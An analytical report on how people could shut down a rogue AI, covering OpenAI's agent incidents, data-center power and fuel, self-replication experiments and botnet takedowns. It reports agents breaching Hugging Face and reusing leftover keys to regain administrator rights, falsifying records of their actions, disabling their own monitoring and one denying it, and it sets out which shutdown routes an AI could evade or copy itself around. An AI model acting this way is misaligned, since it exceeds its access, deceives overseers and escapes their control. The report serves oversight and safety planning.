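When OpenAI published its report in August, it was also building two more tools. One would let staff find and halt tests anywhere in the company, by type of test or type of agent. The other would end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short time. Because it would give people the first chance to act, the second tool would be less autonomous than the fully automatic shutdown that, according to Axios' article on kill switches, OpenAI wants for severe issues. By November, OpenAI was telling critics that it had added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a round-the-clock response,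 according to Inc. Russia.

The company estimates that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate in hindsight, about its own system. The estimate also covers only noticing, the first of the six steps, and noticing was not the problem on June 27.

Safety monitors can be misled if the records they read are false. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, out of roughly 1,300, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The experiments were small, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the software that scored the test, but a falsified record misleads a safety monitor just as well. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says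 its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An automatic shutdown that waits for a signal from such a monitor would not start. OpenAI recommends in its technical report that companies use several overlapping, independent controls and assume that models may attack them.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations check some of this by giving them access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

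### Would the same people be enough against a rogue AI?

These incidents support the view that civilians matter most in a shutdown, at least when an AI runs on its developer's machines (situation A). Soldiers would not have helped OpenAI on June 27, when its staff knew where the agents were and could have stopped them. But for several reasons, these agents were easier to stop than a determined rogue AI would be.

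The most important factor was where the models ran. The agents ran programs inside Hugging Face and used a rented environment at a cloud company as a staging point, but the models issuing the commands stayed on OpenAI's chips, so ending the runs there cut off everything the agents were doing elsewhere. OpenAI's chronology of the incident lists stolen credentials, private data and source code, but no copying of model weights. If a copy had been running on someone else's hardware, OpenAI's shutdown would not have stopped it.

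The agents were trying to pass a test, and mostly did not try to avoid being switched off. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Removing them was still hard. On July 19, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. These leftovers undid a cleanup even though the earlier agents had no plan to survive, so an AI that hid copies of itself on purpose would be much harder to remove.

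People were also slow to stop the agents. The fastest response took five and a half hours from alert to first stop, but it came 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after an internal team first saw signs of trouble. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. The delays did limited damage because the agents did not use the time to establish themselves elsewhere. An AI that could set up a copy on other machines within a few days would have had time to do so in almost every case in the table.

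Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. He is right under RAND's definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents and had to rebuild the systems they had taken over. But OpenAI could stop the agents once its staff decided to. One of the three outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

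None of the incidents tested a shutdown on another company's machines (situation B). The closest parallel is Hugging Face, a victim whose staff could clean their own systems but could not confirm where the agents came from until OpenAI called. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, a security team on call and a reason to get in touch, all of which a small deployer may lack. The attack did not depend on a leading lab's resources. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that his firm's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models.

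We can learn even less from these cases about stopping copies scattered over many machines or countries (situation C). Nobody had to search for a running copy outside its developer's control, persuade a foreign company to turn one off, or confirm that the last one was gone. The closest case was the model version that OpenAI found on July 29, six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down, but it was on the company's own systems.

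## Can the power to a data center be cut?

OpenAI stopped its agents in 2026 by ending their runs in software, without cutting the power. People would cut the power only if they could not stop an AI through software, for example because its developer had no access to the machines. A utility can usually disconnect a data center from the grid in seconds. But the chips will normally keep running on the building's own batteries and generators, and only someone who controls equipment on the site can shut those down.

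### From the substation to the chip

A large data center in northern Virginia, for example, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, gets its electricity over high-voltage lines that run to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Dominion Energy, the local utility, operates the lines and the breakers, which are heavy-duty switches that can interrupt the supply. Dominion follows instructions from PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. PJM balances supply and demand across that area, but it relies on others to disconnect customers. Its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) told large customers that PJM works through the companies that own the transmission lines.

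The data center's owner usually owns the equipment beyond the substation. Power first reaches the site's switchgear, a set of breakers and automatic switches that select the grid or the generators as the source. It then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), whose batteries take over instantly when the grid voltage drops. Cables and smaller breakers distribute the power to the racks, and a power supply inside each server converts it to the low voltage that chips need.

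The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three designs for backup power at data centers. Some sites use central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2 to 5 megawatts each. Others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in every rack. A few use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. A 100-megawatt site would need 20 to 50 central units to cover its whole load, or at least 25,000 of the small ones.

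The batteries can run a site only briefly, through a short disturbance or until the backup generators start. Most backup generators burn diesel, and a typical large one produces 2 or 3 megawatts, so the same 100 MW site needs about 40 of them, plus spares. During an outage, the cooling system also depends on the generators.

The table shows who can switch off each part, and what happens to the chips if nobody does anything else.

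| Part | Who can switch it off | Effect on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | The utility, often on the grid operator's instructions | They keep running on batteries, then on generators |
| Generators | Site staff, or engineers with remote control of the site | None while the grid supply lasts |
| Central UPS units | Site staff, or engineers with remote control of the site | They stop once staff cut the units' output |
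| Breakers that feed the racks | Site staff | They stop at once, or within minutes if the racks have their own batteries |
| Servers | The customer who runs them, or site staff at the rack | They stop |

A grid operator therefore controls only what is in the first row. Generators start when grid voltage disappears, and the utility can't stop them from its control room because their controls are on the customer's side of the substation. Many owners can also start and stop generators from a control room in another city. That gives the company a second way to act if the night shift doesn't answer, but an AI that had taken over the same control system could use it too. The emergency stop on the engine works without a network connection.

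### When the grid supply failed

Three power failures have tested this equipment on a large scale. None involved a rogue AI, but the equipment reacted as it would if a utility cut the power on purpose.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's area. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid, and NERC found that all of it came from data centers.

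The data centers' own controls had disconnected them, and utility equipment had disconnected none. Some of these controls count disturbances and typically switch the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

The Ashburn failure was larger and came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. Reuters first reported that more than 3 gigawatts of demand had been lost (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). PJM later raised the figure to about 3.8 gigawatts, the largest event of its kind it has experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), presented to a PJM committee two weeks after the failure, gives the details and Dominion's preliminary findings.

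A cable had pulled free from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts correctly and the joint overheated. Within 24 seconds, 2,970 megawatts of data centers had left the grid. This sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of data centers to switch to backup power about a minute later. Demand in Dominion's area fell from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts, a drop of more than a fifth. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

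Colgan and colleagues write that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when their grid connection failed. Any rogue AI in those buildings would presumably have kept running too. These events are limited evidence, though, because the longest interruption lasted only some hours and nobody had a reason to stop the generators.

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 lasted longer. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all grid power shortly after midday, and Spain's grid operator did not finish restoring it until the early hours of the next day. Data-center operators in both countries reported that their sites ran on generators until the grid came back. Internet traffic still fell steeply, because homes had no electricity and the batteries in phone masts ran down. An AI in a Madrid data center would have kept running but lost contact with many people.

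The blackout is the closest thing to a test of the wide power cut that Gruetzemacher and the MIRI researchers consider as a last resort. It fits the expectation that well-equipped data centers would run longest. But data centers in Spain and Portugal still had working fuel depots and roads nearby, and nobody had to make diesel last for weeks.

The Virginia events also show how a sudden mass disconnection affects other electricity users. In 2026 the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM's operators had to cut generation quickly to match the lower demand. They brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. According to McLaughlin, people in northern Virginia reported flickering lights and odd noises from refrigerators, and sensors recorded the disturbance as far away as Chicago.

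A grid that lost 3,800 megawatts of demand in about a minute without a blackout could probably survive losing that much on purpose. Operators would do better to disconnect sites in stages, and they would have to reconnect them just as carefully. NERC warns that large loads returning all at once also make the grid hard to balance.

### How long the fuel lasts

After a utility cuts power to a data center, how long the center can keep running depends on its diesel supply. Large diesel generators burn about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, and a road tanker carries about 34,000 liters (9,000 US gallons). Both are typical values and vary with the engine and the truck.

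A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 4,800 megawatt-hours in 48 hours. To supply that, its generators burn about 1.3 million liters of diesel, or 38 tanker loads. If its tanks hold two days' fuel, it needs no deliveries until they are nearly empty, and then it needs 19 tankers a day, or one every 75 minutes.

Tank sizes vary, but many operators keep a day or two of fuel on site and have contracts for priority deliveries after that. Fuel suppliers and drivers are therefore among the people who could stop an AI. If a supplier refused to deliver, the site would start to lose power after a day or two unless its owner found another supplier. An AI that wanted to keep the site running would need dozens of truck drivers to keep coming. It could order fuel with a forged message or a valid account, and the drivers would have no reason to suspect anything unless somebody told them.

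By the same arithmetic, a long regional cut is hard to withstand. If all 3,800 megawatts of the Virginia data centers that left the grid in July 2026 ran on diesel, they would need more than 700 tankers a day, and hospitals and water companies would be asking for the same trucks.

But a fuel blockade works much better against a busy site than against an AI that needs little hardware. Suppose the AI, or the people protecting it, switched off everything except 60 servers and their cooling, which together draw about 1 megawatt. In theory, fuel that lasts 48 hours at full load would then last 200 days. In practice it would run out sooner, though still after weeks or months, because engines waste fuel when lightly loaded and somebody would have to pump diesel from one tank to another.

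### Orders to run on backup power

In 2026 the US government began using emergency orders that cover data-center generators. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency, such as a sudden shortage. Between January and July, Secretary Chris Wright issued at least five orders under this section for the area served by the grid operator PJM.

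The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) lists orders that let the grid operator PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, just before or during the stage at which utilities would otherwise start cutting off households. The first ran from January 26 to 31. Others followed during hot weather in May and at the end of June. Energy Secretary Chris Wright extended the June order on July 3 and issued another on July 14.

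A data center running on its own diesel generators leaves more grid power for everyone else. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) estimated that more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation was available nationwide. That is about nine times the amount that switched to backup power in Virginia in July, although it includes generators at sites other than data centers.

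In the request behind the May order, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026), a senior vice president at PJM, asked on PJM's behalf for express permission for utilities to disconnect data centers from the grid so that the centers would switch automatically to backup generation. A utility that opened the breaker to stop a rogue AI would be taking the same physical step, and the backup generators would start in the same way, making the AI harder to shut down.

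The orders are therefore meant to keep the data center computing while it is off the grid, and the July version requires the generators to run when PJM calls on them. To shut the data center down, somebody would instead have to keep the generators off. It is harder to say whether the law would let officials order that.

In the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), Wright also barred PJM from calling on generators that serve critical needs at hospitals, 911 call centers, water plants, defense facilities and similar places. PJM came close to using the June order during the evening peak on July 2, when demand was high and reserves were tight.

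Some of this preparation would help in a shutdown anyway. In a June revision of its emergency manual, PJM (2026) planned to have utilities notify large customers, who should be ready to run on their own generators, disconnected from the grid, within 15 minutes. A procedure like that gives utilities a list of sites, a way to reach each one and practice with urgent instructions, all of which they would need to pass on a shutdown order. The list leaves out smaller sites, though, because PJM defined large customers as those with at least 50 megawatts of peak demand at one connection point, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026).

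Regulators are drawing up a second list for another reason. Data centers are not currently subject to NERC's standards. After the July event, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained that data centers disconnect too early and over minor disturbances. PJM reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, has ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31, 2026. Savalia (2026) expected mandatory rules to follow quickly because the 2024 event had already shown the problem (*3 GW Off PJM, Again*).

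NERC's draft would register the owners and operators of data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC would then know who runs each large site, which would help anyone who needs to reach them at night. Later rules, which PJM expects in 2027, would require data centers to stay connected through small disturbances. Those rules would make the grid steadier but would not give utilities control over the data centers' generators.

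### Power plants on site

Backup generators run only when the grid fails. More and more data centers also have on-site power plants that supply them in normal operation. Developers build these largely because a grid connection for a very large site can take years. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, installed gas turbines beside its data center in Memphis while it waited for more grid power. Cutting the grid supply has no effect on a site that generates all its own electricity, and at a site that generates half, it may only force staff to switch off the less important machines.

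Government policy also encourages data centers to bring their own power. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM proposed rules on August 13, 2026, for connecting data centers that do so, in line with a pledge the Trump administration promoted. New large customers without their own supply would get a lower grade of service. In a shortage, utilities would reduce these customers' demand or move them onto other power before cutting off households.

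On-site plants also make large data centers harder to see. Data Center Frontier's *PJM Moves to Redefine Behind-the-Meter Power for AI Data Centers* explains that owners have liked to subtract their own generation from their demand, because less demand then appears on the transmission system and they pay lower grid charges. A site that draws 500 megawatts and generates 400 looks from the outside like a 100-megawatt customer. PJM wants to stop this for very large sites, although existing arrangements would continue for the life of their contracts. It aims to share the costs of the grid, but the change would also help officials see more accurately where the large data centers are.

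A data center's gas-fired plant usually burns fuel as it arrives by pipeline, so the pipeline company could stop the plant by closing a valve, even if nobody on the site cooperated. Diesel generators don't have this weakness because their fuel is stored in tanks on site. Closing the valve would therefore cut the power only if the site had no diesel backup, and many sites have it. Solar panels with large batteries need no fuel supplier, but few data centers run on them alone.

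### Powering down a hall by hand

The surest way to stop the chips is for a technician to open the breakers between the UPS and the racks. This cuts power to the racks even if the grid, the batteries and the generators are all working.

In a planned shutdown, the staff would first warn customers, stop the software in the right order and let the servers save their data. In an emergency they would skip these steps and accept some lost data and perhaps a few damaged disks. They would start by checking which racks are in the room and who owns them, because a wrong choice would disconnect someone else's machines. Then they would open the breakers in the distribution cabinets that feed the rows.

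A server in a good data center usually has two power supplies connected to two separate chains of equipment, so that it keeps running if one fails. To cut its power, the staff have to open the breakers on both chains. Racks with their own batteries run for a few minutes longer. The staff can check that the power is off by listening for fans and reading the power meters, which should show nearly zero. Cooling should stay on for a while to carry off the remaining heat.

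The last step is to keep the power off. Electricians routinely put a padlock and a tag on an open breaker so that nobody turns it on while they work. The same lock would stop a colleague who didn't know about the shutdown from restoring power. It would also stop an AI that controlled the building's software from turning the breaker back on, because the lock has to be removed by hand.

Some halls also have an emergency power-off button, installed for fires, that quickly cuts the power to everything in the room. It is unsuitable for a colocation hall with 50 other customers, because it would shut down their equipment too.

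Stopping a whole 100 MW site by hand takes longer. If the staff could not trust the central controls, they would have to visit 20 to 50 UPS units. At an assumed five minutes each, two technicians would need 50 minutes to two hours, plus the time to keep the generators off. The work is dangerous for anyone without training, because a mistake with high-current equipment can cause an explosive electrical arc. Police officers could open the doors but would still need an electrician to shut the site down.

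Few people who can cut the power are on site at any given time. A large data center can run overnight with a handful of technicians and some guards. Keeping two technicians on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and illness. If the same two people have to answer the phone, verify the caller, stop the generators and open the breakers, the shutdown could stall because one of them is sick or someone deceives them. The owner can lower this risk at little expense by writing the procedure down, naming who may order it and having each shift practice it on an empty data hall.

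### Is electricity a useful safety lever?

Some people who work on AI governance think the power supply deserves more attention as a way to control dangerous AI. Their main argument is that a company can copy a model to another country in hours, but large data centers are impossible to move and easy to find because of their substations and cooling towers. A company also needs permission from utilities and local governments long before it switches a data center on, so officials have time to set conditions, such as a manual cut-off for the generators or a tested telephone line to the control room.

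They add that cutting the power fails in different ways from other safeguards. If an AI sends its operators false logs, the utility's meter still shows how much power the data center is using. A utility crew can open a breaker even if a company under commercial pressure ignores its own safety team or smugglers evade controls on chips. A shutdown route that depends on people and equipment the AI has never touched protects against a single cause disabling every safeguard, even if the route is slow.

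The argument is sound for very large sites, with some limits. A meter shows how much power a building uses, but not what its computers are doing. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the cyber agent in the colocation center would have looked like an ordinary paying customer on any meter. But power readings could expose a site that claimed to be idle while running at full load, which would help find an AI that has taken over unused machines.

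Opponents of cutting the power argue that a data center can too easily keep running on generators, and that a cut affects too many other users. It affects the building's other tenants and may affect nearby customers who share the same substation. Technicians at the racks can stop one agent without shutting down the rest of the building, as long as they are willing and still control the site.

Whether cutting grid power helps depends on whether the data center's staff cooperate. If they do, they can shut the site down themselves, and the utility is hardly needed, except perhaps to make sure that nobody turns the site back on. If they refuse or cannot be reached, cutting the grid supply leaves the site running only until its generators are out of fuel, and the authorities can use that time to stop deliveries and get somebody inside. An operator who has to find 19 tankers of fuel a day may also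 decide to cooperate. Cutting the power only helps if the AI cannot use the same days to copy itself elsewhere, so the network connection would have to be cut first.

Cutting power to small sites is harder because they are harder to identify. An eight-chip server draws about 10 to 15 kilowatts, similar to a home electric car charger. Fifty megawatts, the threshold for PJM's emergency rules, would run roughly 3,000 of these servers. An AI running on a few hundred could therefore be in a building that no grid operator has listed, and an AI running on one could be in a garage, where the utility would see only another customer with a high bill.

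## Can copies on other people's computers be found and stopped?

In situation C, an AI's copies are scattered over many machines, and nobody has a complete list of them. Cloud providers, network companies and the police would each have to find some of the copies. They have done similar work against botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals infect with malicious software and control from a distance. But unlike botnet software, which runs on almost any computer, a large AI model needs rare and expensive machines.

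### What hardware does a copy need?

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to AI chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made one of the largest models that anyone can download. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them for each piece of text it produces, which saves computation, but the memory still has to hold them all. According to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, the weights fill roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers.

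Smaller models need much less hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, with four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest ran on two data-center chips and the others on one each. DeepSeek V4 Pro is between these and Kimi K3 in size. It has 1.6 trillion weights, according to NVIDIA, and its file is about 960 gigabytes, according to vLLM's setup guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The last column of the table is a rough judgment.

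| Model | Weights | Smallest practical hardware | Who has such machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | One chip with 80 GB of memory | Many companies, universities and small cloud providers |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | Two chips with 80 GB each | The same, but fewer of them |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | One server with eight recent chips | Cloud providers, large companies, some universities |
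| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | One server with eight of the newest chips (288 GB each) | Cloud providers and AI companies |

Phones and office laptops could not run any of these at a useful speed. The newsletter Import AI (2025) made a similar point about malware that relies on an AI model already installed on the infected machine, since most computers have neither such a model nor a chip powerful enough to run one. But the smallest model in the table would fit on a good gaming computer, because it takes up 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight. An AI could also split a large model across many home computers, but the parts would have to exchange data for every word, and home internet connections would make that extremely slow.

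Storing a model is much easier than running it. An ordinary hard disk can hold Kimi K3's weights, and a stored file uses no electricity and sends no traffic. Gruetzemacher's dormant copies could sit on machines too weak to run them until a person or another program moved them to better hardware. Moving 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two days over a home connection that uploads at 50 megabits per second.

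An agent can also spread without copying its model. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explains that agents built on closed models copy only their program and settings, because they reach the model through the provider's online service. Such copies start quickly and run on cheap computers, but the developer can stop them all by refusing their requests. They belong to situation A even if they run in many countries. The harder problem arises only when an AI's weights have left the developer.

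### How well can models copy themselves?

In November 2024 METR published an analysis that treated "rogue replication" as a distinct kind of threat, in which AI agents acquire money and computers, copy themselves and evade shutdown. The AI models of the time could not complete every step.

Tests in 2025 found that models could do many of the parts of self-replication. RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, tests whether models can obtain resources, get weights out, set them up on new machines and stay there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the benchmark's 20 kinds of task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, still placed GPT-5 well short of replicating on its own. GPT-5 completed software tasks of a little over two hours half the time, and the survey estimated that replication would require completing tasks lasting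 weeks. Newer models handle much longer tasks, so that gap has narrowed.

In 2026, Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by instructing models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%. GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. These two closed models copied a Qwen model because they have no access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%.

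In another experiment, the smallest Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy carried out the next break-in, and nobody helped after the first instruction.

These conditions were much easier than real ones. Each server had one simple security flaw, no further defenses, and a suitable chip. The models were also following instructions, so the results show what they can do, not what they would choose to do.

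Even an AI that copies itself easily has to do so faster than people remove the copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) expresses this as a race: a population of copies persists if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the left side is the rate at which new copies appear and the right side is the rate at which people take copies down. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 copies produce ten new ones a day. If people remove 15 a day, the last copy is gone after 20 days. If they remove eight a day, they never finish.

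Removing copies one at a time also warns the rest. People might do better to locate the copies quietly and remove them all on the same day, but any they miss could rebuild the population. If a population doubles every three days and people remove 95 of 100 copies, the remaining five become 100 again in about 13 days. The number of suitable machines limits this growth, because each new copy needs somewhere to run.

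### What can cloud providers do?

Most machines that can run a large model are in data centers, and many belong to companies that rent them out. A cloud provider can verify customers' identities, suspend an account and stop its machines remotely. The shutdown takes minutes once the provider knows which account to stop. The provider's billing records also show who rents servers with many AI chips, which shortens the search.

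But a provider usually can't tell what a customer's model is doing. Privacy promises, and sometimes encryption, keep the provider from looking, and a rogue copy's chip use looks much like that of a company running a chatbot. Identity checks fail if the AI uses a genuine customer's account, as the agent in the colocation example did, or pays a person to open one. Checks on new customers also don't affect copies on machines that a university or company owns.

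Each provider also sees only its own machines. The four machines in the Palisade experiment came from three small cloud companies, so an investigator who found one copy would have needed to contact the other companies to trace the rest.

Botnet cases show that providers help when told what to look for. In the Netherlands, a researcher's tip led police to 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million infected devices, according to the cybersecurity agency NCSC (2026). Daily Security Review's *Dutch Police Seize 200+ Servers in 17-Million-Device Botnet Takedown* (2026) reports that the hosting company shut the servers down once it learned what they were for. After another 2026 operation, with Canada and Germany, the US Department of Justice thanked Amazon Web Services, Google, Oracle, DigitalOcean and the payment company PayPal, among others.

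With a register of large chips, officials would know which companies to call. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or to inspecting data centers regularly. Chips that report their own location would be more useful for finding a stolen or resold server, but they consider that technology not yet ready.

### What can network companies do?

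An internet provider can usually tell which customer was using an IP address at a given time. It can disconnect that customer or block traffic to and from particular addresses. The companies with lines into a site can also isolate the whole site if they all cooperate.

However, an internet address doesn't reliably identify a single machine. Investigators linked more than 11 million addresses to the Sality botnet, although it never had more than about one million infected computers at a time, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Home connections change addresses over time, and hundreds of customers may share one address. If a provider blocks a shared address, it also cuts off people who have nothing to do with the AI.

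Network traffic doesn't reliably reveal a running copy either, because the copy may exchange little more than text, which uses less bandwidth than a video call. The long transfer that creates a new copy of a large model is easier to notice, but companies also send backups of that size. Network companies would need a list of suspicious addresses from a developer, a victim or the police before they could do much. Disconnecting the copies would then limit the harm but not stop them. A worldwide internet shutdown would do the same, with far more disruption for everyone else.

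### Two botnet takedowns

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a service that sold other criminals access to victims' computers. Sality started in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to files. Police acted against Emotet in January 2021 and against Sality on August 31, 2026.

| | Emotet | Sality |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | About 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Up to one million at its peak, more than 15,000 at the end |
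| Control | Several hundred servers around the world | No central server; infected computers passed instructions to one another |
| Countries whose authorities took part | Netherlands, Germany, United States, United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada, Ukraine | United States, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania |
| Coordination | Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation | US authorities, with Europol and Eurojust |
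| Preparation | Nearly two years | Europol had supported the work since 2017 |
| Did it return? | Yes, after almost ten months | No reported return so far |

Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how investigators took control of Emotet's servers and redirected infected computers to machines run by the police. The National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021) reports that at least 700 servers were taken down. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, and its officers abroad alerted authorities in more than 50 countries.

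In April 2021 the police had the Emotet malware uninstall itself from infected computers, which removed nearly every copy. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that it came back in November, when another criminal group's botnet, TrickBot, reinstalled it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. The new network was small at first. Despite the removal, the people behind Emotet could still rebuild it, and they had an ally with access to victims.

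Sality was harder to attack because, as Europol noted, botnets of this kind have no single point to shut down. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, inserted its own machines into the network until infected computers communicated only with them. Most of the infected computers were behind firewalls, so the researchers had to wait for each one to make contact, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). Police in the four countries seized the web domains that Sality used, while the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to find and warn the owners of infected computers.

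The armed forces had only a small link to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists the Pentagon's criminal investigators, who did police work and took part because they protect the Defense Department's networks. The announcement mentions no arrest, so whoever ran Sality may be free to try again. Emotet returned after a long absence, so a few quiet months would not be enough to show that the Sality takedown had worked.

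### How far does the comparison hold?

Both kinds of search involve machines in many countries, and the owners often don't know what is running on them. No single company or police force can see the whole network, which can grow back after a partial cleanup. The botnet operations also show that companies and police forces can act on the same day if they have time to prepare.

An AI would be easier to find than a botnet in one respect, because it needs much better hardware. Hardly any of the 17 million devices in the Dutch case could have run even the smallest model in the table. Someone looking for copies of Kimi K3 could start with the owners of suitable servers and ignore nearly every other computer.

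Cutting communications works much less well against a rogue AI than against Sality, whose computers could do nothing new once they lost contact with their operator. Each copy of a rogue AI is its own operator, and it can keep making plans and looking for new machines as long as it has any connection. Police would have to stop the machines or isolate them completely.

Preparation could also take too long. Investigators spent nearly two years mapping Emotet while the gang kept operating. Against an AI they might have only days, and it could notice the investigation and move. However, these investigations were probably slow partly because the harm was tolerable. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator took at least $150,000 with its main tool of the past eight years, which is too little to make a case urgent for governments. Governments would put far more people on a rogue AI, but they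 would still face some delays in getting records from foreign companies.

### What can the police do that others can't?

A cloud company can shut down only its own machines, but police with a warrant can search a home, an office or a data center and take the computers away. If a server's owner refuses to turn it off, this may be the only lawful way to stop a copy running on it. Seizing the disks also gives investigators evidence about other copies.

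The police can also go after the people who help the AI. An AI on other people's computers might need somebody to rent space, install chips, open bank accounts or collect payments. Some of these helpers would know what they were doing, and others would think they worked for an ordinary company. Police can arrest the knowing helpers and question the others, and both may know where the machines are. Arrests can also deter other people from helping.

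In criminal cases, one discovery can lead to the next. In an early phase of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware, police seized a database containing the names of a botnet's customers, which they used to make further arrests and search houses (ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*). In the November 2025 phase, police took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers, searched 11 places in Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and arrested a suspect in Athens (National Technology's *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*). Ten countries took part (Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation*, 2025).

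Payments can also be traced. British investigators found that the Emotet gang had moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its servers. The investigators used payment and registration details to identify suspects. An AI that rents or buys chips would probably leave similar records, unless it only used machines it had broken into.

However, police can't shut down a server as quickly as a cloud provider can. They need an address, legal authority and enough officers with computer skills. They also have to choose between unplugging a server at once, which stops the copy on it, and keeping it running long enough to learn where the other copies are.

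### What if a country refuses to help?

Police powers end at the border, so a force depends on local police to act abroad. Before an operation against a criminal proxy service in March 2026, Eurojust passed judicial requests to Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary and Romania. The authorities then took down 24 servers in seven countries. This method works as long as the government of each country involved agrees.

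A government might refuse to help because it distrusts the country that asks, doesn't believe the warning, or wants the AI for itself. It may also lack the staff to act. In either case, foreign police could do nothing to the machines, and hostile officials might even learn from a detailed request where to find a valuable model.

Other countries could still weaken those copies from outside. A foreign cloud company can stop machines it operates there, unless the local government takes them over. Banks and virtual currency platforms can freeze funds, as American authorities did with about €3.5 million in the proxy case. Network companies can block traffic from the sites, and chip makers can withhold replacement parts. These measures make it harder for the copies to act abroad or multiply, but the copies keep running. Stopping them would require the host government to change its mind or other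 countries to act against it, possibly with armed force. The host country's own hospitals and banks are also at risk.

### Could people remove every copy?

Some researchers think dispersed copies would be practically impossible to eradicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said after the 2026 experiments that people were quickly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Barnett and colleagues warn that a model could become impossible to control if its weights spread.

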